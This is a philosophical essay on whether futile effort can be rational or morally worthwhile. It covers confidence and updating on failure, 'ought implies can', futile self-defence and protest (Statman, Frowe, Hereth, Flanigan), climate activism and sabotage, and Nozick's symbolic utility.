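Suppose a climber's chance of clearing the gap is 20 percent plus half her confidence. If she is certain she will fail, she has a 20 percent chance, and if she is certain she will succeed, she has a 70 percent chance. Her confidence matches her real chance only when both are 40 percent. James is right that she should want to be more confident than that, since the extra confidence could raise her chance by up to 30 points. But to gain all 30 points, she has to believe falsely that she is bound to succeed.

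Her certainty does no harm if jumping is her only way off the mountain. But if she could stay put and have an 80 percent chance of rescue, it would lead her to jump and accept a 70 percent chance instead. She would do better to assess the odds calmly while she decides, and to stop thinking about them once she starts her run. McKinnon's "as if" allows this, because a person can act confidently without holding a false belief.

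Confidence also helps only where success depends on the person who has it. It can't get a climber across a twenty-metre gap. An engineer's belief in her rocket doesn't affect the asteroid, but it may affect how carefully she checks the fuel valves and whether anyone agrees to help her. In a large campaign, the effect on other people may matter more. Lenzi, in *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future*, reports that Moellendorf draws on Martin Luther King's thinking about mass movements to argue that a climate movement needs hope. If people join only when they think others will, shared hope can be self-fulfilling, as the belief that the levee would hold could be in the river town.

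### How much failure should change your mind

The climber needs to stay confident for only a few seconds, but someone working against a catastrophe may need to do so for decades while evidence of failure accumulates. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (2019) that people often abandon long projects because setbacks make them lose confidence that they will succeed. Ignoring setbacks seems irrational because they are real evidence, but Morton and Paul reply that people often have some latitude in when to change their minds in response to evidence. Someone committed to a difficult goal may reasonably demand more evidence of failure than an observer would before she revises her expectations.

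Suppose a researcher thinks that her approach is as likely to be sound as not. If it is sound, each experiment has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, none will succeed. An observer who updates after every failure lowers the chance that the approach is sound as follows:

| Failures in a row | Chance that the approach is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |
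| 20 | 1% |

If researchers quit as soon as they thought their approach was more likely to be wrong than right, a single failure would make them quit, and 80 percent of those with a sound approach would abandon it. If they reconsidered only after five failures, about 33 percent would. But everyone with an unsound approach would then run four more useless experiments.

A critic could say that the researcher doesn't need special standards of evidence to carry on. She can agree with the observer that the chance her approach is sound is down to 25 percent, and still think that's high enough to be worth another experiment. This is often the better policy, since she can then give an honest answer when a funder asks about her prospects. Morton and Paul's account is most useful for people who can't work hard on something they think will probably fail. They might decide in advance to run five experiments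 before reconsidering, so that they don't reopen the question after every bad week.

However she does it, the delay has to end. By the twentieth failure, she and the observer should both think the approach is almost certainly wrong. If she is still as confident as she was at the start, she has stopped weighing the evidence differently and is ignoring it, like the man who spent his life building a time machine.

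Morton and Paul also think that how long a person should persist depends on their circumstances. A researcher with a permanent post can run four failed experiments and still have an income. One living on her savings may lose her home before the fifth, so it may be reasonable for her to stop sooner, even if she has seen the same results.

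## Does trying have moral worth if it cannot succeed?

The researcher who runs a sixth experiment still thinks it might work. Suppose she later becomes certain that she cannot prevent the catastrophe. Many people would admire her for carrying on, and some would think less of her if she stopped, but it is hard to say why.

One reason to think someone may stop trying is the principle that *ought implies can*, which philosophers usually associate with Immanuel Kant. It holds that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A lifeguard with two broken legs has no duty to swim out to a drowning man. Likewise, if nobody has the means to deflect an asteroid, nobody has a duty to deflect it.

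The principle that ought implies can leaves room for a duty to try. Deflecting an asteroid and trying to deflect it are different acts, and a space agency with eight months until impact may be able to do only the second. On Estlund's definition of ability, the agency can't deflect the asteroid, because trying would probably fail. On a looser definition, it can if it has any real chance of success. Under both definitions, its engineers can start work, so the principle does not excuse them from trying.

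It doesn't show that they have a duty to try either. Whether they do depends on how many lives the attempt might save and how much sacrifice it would require, and a duty that is strong at even odds may disappear at one in a billion. Dout and Obst, in *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping for a More Just Climate*, add that despair can make climate action seem too demanding. They defend a duty to act in hope, which differs for more and less advantaged people.

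People can also be to blame for being unable to act. A watchman who drinks himself unconscious can't raise the alarm, but he could have stayed sober. A government that ignored an asteroid for forty years may have no duty to stop it in the final week, but its citizens can still blame it for not acting earlier.

The conclusion of the argument from futility is that there is no *reason* to act, which is a stronger claim than that there is no duty to act. Some philosophers extend the principle that "ought" implies "can" to reasons. Bart Streumer argues that if we could have reasons to do the impossible, we would have reasons to travel back in time and prevent the Crusades. If he is right, someone who can't prevent a catastrophe has no reason to prevent it, but she may still have a reason to do something else, such as refuse to take part in causing it.

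An essay published by Big Think says that Kantians think we have obligations of justice even when fulfilling them is futile. This is compatible with the principle that "ought implies can", because a coal company can stop selling coal even if the planet would warm just as much without it. The essay suggests that climate optimists tend to be consequentialists, while pessimists tend to be Kantians. It asks how many optimists would still call for large efforts to cut emissions if those efforts were almost certain to fall short.

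### A good will and a good choice

Kant wrote in 1785 that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if its greatest efforts achieved nothing. He meant a will that summons every means in its power, not one that merely wishes people well. A person who really wants to stop an asteroid will look for the plan most likely to stop it, so Kant's praise does not support choosing a hopeless plan over a promising one.

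Admiring a person is also different from agreeing with her choice. Suppose a doctor spends all night trying to revive a patient whose heart has stopped for good, while a man in the next room dies of a wound she could have closed. Her devotion is admirable, but she should have treated the man next door. Conversely, a mayor who repairs the levee only to win votes has made the right decision, though he deserves little admiration for it.

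Kant wrote that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. This doesn't answer the argument from futility, which is about what people have reason to do. An answer would have to show that an act can still be the right thing to do when it can't achieve its aim.

### Harming an attacker who can't be stopped

The best candidates for futile acts that still have moral worth come from the ethics of self-defence. In a case described by the philosopher Helen Frowe, Eric is raping Fran. She isn't strong enough to stop him, but she breaks his wrist. Almost everyone thinks she is morally permitted to do so.

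Two widely accepted principles imply that she may not. Under the *success condition*, harm done in defence is justified only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Under the *necessity condition*, the defender must use the least harmful means that would work. As Flanigan (2023) explains in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, breaking Eric's wrist can't stop the rape, so it can't be necessary for stopping it, and unnecessary harm seems gratuitous.

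By the same reasoning, the fighters of the Warsaw ghetto were wrong to kill German soldiers, because they had almost no hope of saving their own lives. Daniel Statman, quoted in *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022), called this implication "shocking". But he also saw why people accept the success condition. A failed war kills many people and achieves nothing in return. Without such a condition, a government could justifiably send thousands of conscripts to die in a war it was bound to lose.

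Flanigan reports that most philosophers who work on the question reject three simple replies: that Fran acts wrongly but nobody should blame her, that her resistance deters other attackers, and that Eric deserves a broken wrist. Fran doesn't seem to need an excuse, and we would still think she may resist if we learned that nobody would ever hear about it. If desert were the explanation, a stranger would apparently be allowed to break Eric's wrist a year later.

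### Defending honour

Statman's own answer, published in 2008, is that Fran faces two threats. Eric is attacking her body, and he is threatening her honour by treating her as an object. She can't stop the physical attack, but by fighting back she shows that she is not "just" a passive object. Her resistance therefore meets the success condition as a defence of her honour. Statman says the Warsaw fighters were also fighting for their honour and not for their lives.

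Jeff McMahan prefers to say that victims defend their dignity, and Frowe that they defend their moral standing, meaning their status as people to whom others owe decent treatment. Both terms avoid the association of honour with duels and honour killings, but they raise another difficulty, which Statman had foreseen. On most accounts, nobody can lose her dignity or moral standing, however badly others treat her, so it is unclear how she could need violence to protect them. Supporters can say that resistance *affirms* dignity. Flanigan replies that we don't normally let people hurt others to affirm something.

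Hereth objects that Statman's answer insults victims who do not fight. If Fran would keep her honour without resisting, she doesn't need to break Eric's wrist to protect it, and the necessity condition forbids her to. If she would lose it by not resisting, then rape victims who freeze, or decide that fighting is too dangerous, are left with less honour than those who fight, which Hereth finds repugnant.

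To answer possible replies, Hereth separates honour as moral character or reputation from honour as proper treatment by others. Someone whose honour is damaged in the first sense ought to feel ashamed, Hereth argues, but Fran would have nothing to be ashamed of if she had not resisted. To defend honour in the second sense, violence would have to make someone treat Fran properly. Decent bystanders will respect her whether or not she fights, and she can respect herself either way. If breaking Eric's wrist made him treat her properly, he would stop, and her resistance would not have been futile.

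The claim about shame is doubtful, since a slandered man can lose his reputation without having anything to be ashamed of. Statman could say that Fran likewise protects her reputation among people who wrongly look down on victims who don't fight. But their opinion is a poor reason for breaking someone's wrist, so this reply keeps his view consistent but makes it less appealing. Hereth's objection doesn't solve the puzzle either, and Hereth admits that it may be just as repugnant to forbid Fran to resist.

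### How much force may honour justify?

Defensive harm must also be *proportionate*, meaning it must not be excessive compared with the harm it is meant to avert. Flanigan argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who says Fran is defending her honour.

If threats to honour are fairly minor, as Statman thinks, they don't justify serious injuries, just as we don't let people break wrists over insults. Statman therefore proposes that when a victim can't stop the physical attack, she may defend her honour with as much force as the physical attack would justify. He concedes that this is odd, and his only reason for it is that it gives the right answers.

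Frowe holds instead that the threat to moral standing grows with the physical attack and adds to it. To see what follows, give death a seriousness of 100. Suppose that someone beats a helpless man out of hatred, causing an injury with a seriousness of 75, and that the affront to the victim's standing is 40 percent as bad as the injury:

75 + (0.40 × 75) = 105

If the victim can only kill the attacker or do nothing, killing is now proportionate, although it would not have been if the attacker had inflicted the same injury for money and without contempt. Flanigan thinks this greatly revises what most people believe about ordinary self-defence. They think that if someone is about to break your arm, you may do roughly that much harm to prevent it, and the insult doesn't justify doing more.

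This objection is weaker than Hereth's. Many legal systems punish an assault more severely when racial hatred motivated it, so the idea that contempt makes an attack worse is not strange, although punishment follows different rules from self-defence. Flanigan also acknowledges that intuitions about proportionality vary widely, and some philosophers would allow a defender to do several times as much harm as she prevents.

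### Resistance as a way of saying no

Flanigan thinks that Fran is protesting rather than defending anything, and that to protest is to express rejection. Sometimes a person can adequately say no only by kicking or scratching.

The main example is Frederick Douglass, who as a young man lived in slavery under Edward Covey, a farmer known as a "slave breaker". When Covey asked whether he meant to persist in his resistance, Douglass answered that he did, "come what might". Douglass had good reason to expect a worse beating or even death, but Covey gave up and never harmed him again. Flanigan holds that Douglass would have been equally justified if he had lost, because he was refusing to accept what Covey did to him.

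On this view, the protest is justified because it is a *fitting response*, one that the situation merits apart from any good it brings about, just as kindness merits gratitude. A fitting response also has to be adequate. If your sister gives you a kidney, a text message saying "thanks" is too little. The necessity condition limits how much force a defender may use, but adequacy requires the response to be strong enough, and a terrible wrong may call for something much more forceful than words.

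Flanigan supports this with P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a danger to be managed and treating him as a person we can complain to and quarrel with. A defender who throws a grenade at an attacker treats him much as she would treat a runaway railcar, whereas a protester addresses him as a person. Statman says that resistance communicates something to the aggressor, which describes protest better than defence.

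In a companion paper, *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, Flanigan asks what is special about futility, since victims can reject a wrong whether or not they can stop it. Flanigan answers that the wrongdoer has often taken away the victim's remedies himself. Suppose a kidnapper builds a fence so high that his prisoner can't escape even by attacking him. Under the success condition, she loses her permission to hurt him because of the fence. Flanigan finds this result perverse and considers blocking her escape an additional wrong, because it shows that the kidnapper doesn't regard her as having any claims against him.

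The protest view deals better than Statman's with victims who don't resist. A fitting response is more than permissible but less than required. Fran isn't obliged to fight, just as we aren't obliged to blame everyone who deserves blame. But Flanigan says that adequate protest is "called for", and that people who don't thank a benefactor fall short of a standard. A victim who stays silent might seem to fall short in the same way. Flanigan replies that the victim may waive any complaint against herself, and that the risk of further harm may outweigh whatever reason she has to protest. These replies soften the implication but don't entirely remove it. The philosopher Carol Hay, whom Hereth discusses, offers a gentler standard for people who can do nothing safely. She thinks that in some cases simply recognising that one's situation is wrong counts as resistance.

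### Can expression justify violence?

The weakest step in Flanigan's argument is from "fitting" to "permissible". Anger may be a fitting response to an insult, but feeling angry does not harm the other person as breaking his wrist would. If his wrist is broken, he will want to know why the message had to take that form. Flanigan treats fittingness as a basic notion that nobody can explain in other terms, so there is little to say to a critic who accepts that rejection is fitting but denies that this could make an injury permissible.

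The critic can point to non-violent protests against grave wrongs, such as Gandhi's Salt March and the marches from Selma to Montgomery, which expressed opposition as clearly as any riot. If these protests were adequate, violence in the same circumstances would seem gratuitous after all. Flanigan answers that non-violent protesters often suffer more, as many of the marchers did when the police beat them, and that victims needn't accept this suffering to spare their attackers. Where protesters would suffer equally either way, Flanigan argues that non-violence is gracious because it offers wrongdoers love they do not merit, and so isn't strictly the fitting response.

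That is hard to believe of Selma. The marchers may have been gracious to the police, but they also rejected segregation in a way the whole country understood. Adequacy is also difficult to measure. People convinced that their cause is the gravest in the world will easily conclude that words are not enough, and proportionality will not restrain them much if they are comparing a broken window, or a broken leg, with the end of civilisation.

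The protest view does not normally allow killing, because a victim who can kill her attacker can usually defend herself, and Flanigan thinks protest is the fitting response to wrongs the victim can't overcome. But the Warsaw fighters killed German soldiers and still could not overcome the wrong, and their uprising is one of the cases the theory is supposed to explain. Flanigan says that whether protesters may kill in such cases depends on whether they can express anything to someone by killing him, or can address a collective, such as a state, by killing an agent who shares enough of the responsibility. Another possibility is that much of the fighting was ordinary defence. The fighters had already interrupted one deportation and could still hope to delay the next by a day. The success condition applies to each act separately, so an uprising that could not save the ghetto may have included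 many acts that protected someone for a few hours.

### Protest against an inevitable disaster

In *Justifying Futile Climate Activism*, Lai asks what would follow if climate disaster were inevitable. Activists who block a road usually say they are raising awareness or putting pressure on politicians. If nothing can prevent the disaster, these defences fail, and the burdens they impose on other people look needless. Lai answers that activists still need to convey their rejection to polluters, and that forceful action is sometimes the only adequate way to do so.

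Lai and Flanigan (2026), in *Justifying Futile Climate Resistance*, apply the protest view to climate activism. Flanigan sets three conditions for fitting protest:

- **Direction.** Activists must aim the protest at those responsible. Flanigan says it mattered that the rioters in Detroit in 1967 damaged property in Detroit and not in Windsor, the Canadian city across the river.
- **Proportionality.** It must not be excessive compared with the wrong.
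- **Adequacy.** It must be forceful enough to express how serious the wrong is.

Assuming that disaster is inevitable simplifies the real case, in which cutting emissions still does some good. Activism can therefore save lives, but it can also cause deaths if it backfires. Suppose a blockade angers voters enough that parliament delays a law, and the delay adds a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On Bressler's central estimate, about 225 people would die as a result. Flanigan holds that protest can be fitting even when it is counterproductive, but accepts that its bad effects may count against it on other grounds. When those effects are deaths from the wrong the activists are protesting, it is hard to see how the protest could be worth it.

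Flanigan's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification*, written for the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), argues that the first question about a radical protest should be what the protesters said and whether they said it well, not what they achieved. One of its examples is the White Rose, a group that distributed pamphlets against the Nazis in Munich in 1942 and whose members were killed for it. Few people think the regime's survival made the pamphlets pointless. But the pamphlets harmed only the people who wrote them, so the example supports futile protest in general much better than futile protest that hurts others.

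### People who only wanted to get to work

The direction condition is hard to meet in a city. *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* describes how Extinction Rebellion occupied major transport hubs in Melbourne, Adelaide and Canberra. The activists apologised for the disruption and said it would be nothing compared with what was coming if the climate ran out of control. That comparison might justify the disruption if the occupations helped to prevent the worse harm, but if the disaster is inevitable, commuters will suffer both.

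Flanigan suggests that citizens of a democracy may share responsibility for what their governments do, and so may have to accept some of the burdens of protest. This is plausible for a ten-minute delay but less so as the burden grows, and it does not apply to children or foreign visitors. If the transport hub is a railway station, many of the people delayed are those who chose not to drive. Another Australian group, Frontline Action on Coal, tried to obstruct a coal mine in Queensland directly, which satisfies the direction condition far more easily. Hunger strikers avoid the problem because they harm only themselves.

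Some defenders of climate sabotage justify it without appealing to what it expresses. Manson, in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, compares it to destroying an attacker's weapon. Manson's cases include Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged an oil pipeline in the United States. Manson still requires a reasonable chance of success, so a saboteur who believed that the disaster was inevitable could not use this defence to justify trying to prevent it. *Not just war* (2026) argues that the dominant form of contemporary just war theory can't justify violent climate protest at all. If both are right, any justification in hopeless cases has to come from the protest view, which is weakest when people outside the dispute get hurt.

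### When there is nobody to protest against

No one wrongs us when an asteroid strikes. Flanigan accepts that some futile situations are simply tragic and do not call for protest, and says that shouting into the void may be cathartic or poetic but isn't fitting protest. The theory therefore gives people no reason to resist a purely natural catastrophe that they can't prevent.

However, few catastrophes are purely natural in their effects. If a space agency could have built a rocket to stop an asteroid, but its director cancelled the project to save money, people can protest against her negligence even after it is too late to build one. They would still have no one to protest to if the catastrophe were natural and nobody could ever have prevented it.

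Those responsible may also be dead by the time the harm occurs. McLaughlin (2023), in *Climate Resistance and the Far Future*, points out that many harms of climate change arrive long after the emissions that cause them. People in 2150 may have nobody to confront, and McLaughlin thinks this threatens their access to self-assertion, solidarity and testimony, which depend on being able to address someone. Their situation may be demeaning and isolating as well as dangerous. This gives people alive now a reason to protest on behalf of those who come later, while the executives and ministers responsible can still hear the protest.

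### Self-respect, dissociation and symbols

Other philosophers argue that hopeless protest still achieves something good. Bernard Boxill argued in 1976 that people who protest against their own mistreatment gain evidence of their self-respect. Someone who pretends to be servile to stay safe may, after years, no longer be sure that she is pretending. Protesting removes that doubt, even if it brings her no relief and provokes further injury.

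Flanigan objects that Boxill's account does not explain why people protest on behalf of others, since I can't give you evidence of your self-respect by marching for you. The account also implies that a woman already secure in her self-respect has less reason to fight back than one who isn't. Boxill has identified a real benefit of protest, but it isn't what makes Fran's resistance permissible.

In 1979, Thomas Hill considered protest where there is no reasonable hope of preventing an injustice or doing any other good. He argued that its value lies in the attitudes it expresses, and that it can fulfil a duty to dissociate oneself from evil. This argument fits people who belong to the group doing the wrong. An engineer who resigns from a company because she thinks its product will kill people has dissociated herself from it, even if the company replaces her the next day. The argument gives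 much less support to violence, because the engineer can usually dissociate herself by leaving and saying why.

Robert Nozick's account reaches further. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed that an act can have *symbolic utility*, which is value that it gets from what it stands for. His examples include anti-drug laws that people go on supporting when the evidence suggests they don't work, because the laws stand for opposition to drug use. He suggested judging an act by a weighted sum of three quantities:

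value of the act = (*w*₁ × causal) + (*w*₂ × evidential) + (*w*₃ × symbolic)

The causal term is the expected value of what the act brings about. The evidential term is the expected value of the world given the news that someone has done the act, which could give Dummett's chief a motive for dancing after the hunt was over. The symbolic term is the value of what the act expresses or represents. For a futile act, the causal term is zero before subtracting the effort and any harm involved, but the total can still be positive.

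Unlike the accounts based on protest, this one doesn't require a wrongdoer, so it applies to the asteroid case. A woman who goes to Kansas and fires her ray gun at the asteroid, knowing that far too few others have come, may be expressing her love of the world. But Nozick did not say how large the weights should be, so his formula can be used to justify almost any gesture that means enough to the person making it, including the drug law that fills prisons without reducing drug use. People who enjoy the symbolism of an act are also poorly placed to judge how much it harms others.

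### What else the effort could have done

A consequentialist will say that the real trouble with futile effort is that it takes time that could have done good elsewhere. If 200 activists each spend a 40-hour week on a blockade that can't achieve anything, they use 8,000 hours. Had they worked those hours for $15 an hour, they could have given $120,000 to the malaria charity, which saves a life for every $5,000. The activists have expressed their opposition to the polluters, but 24 people have died whom they could have saved.

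*Love and Rage in the Anthropocene* reports Theodor Adorno's related worry that desperate interventions easily turn into "actionism", which repeats the self-centred thinking behind the crisis they respond to. An activist who cares mainly about having taken a stand may not notice that doing so harms someone else.

Defenders of protest can answer that morality does not require people to spend every hour where it would do most good. Nobody accuses a man who spends a week of his holiday fishing of letting 24 people, or even one, die. If he may go fishing, he may presumably protest. This is a fair answer for someone giving up her own free time, but it shows only that she may protest. It does not show that a charity founded to prevent deaths may spend its donors' money on a gesture, or justify what the protest imposes on commuters.

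The consequentialist's objection has much less force against Fran or Douglass. Fran isn't neglecting anyone by breaking Eric's wrist, because she couldn't be helping anyone else at that moment. She may also be wrong that resistance is futile. Douglass expected to lose and won, and Hereth cites evidence that violent resistance rarely leads to further injury for victims of sexual assault. A consequentialist who considered these chances, and how knowing that victims may fight back affects attackers in general, could often permit resistance that the success condition seems to forbid.

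She would be stricter with someone who has other options. Suppose the asteroid is a week away and nothing can stop it. A doctor who spends the week launching fireworks at it may be expressing something true about how much the world is worth, but she could have spent that time giving her patients morphine for their pain.
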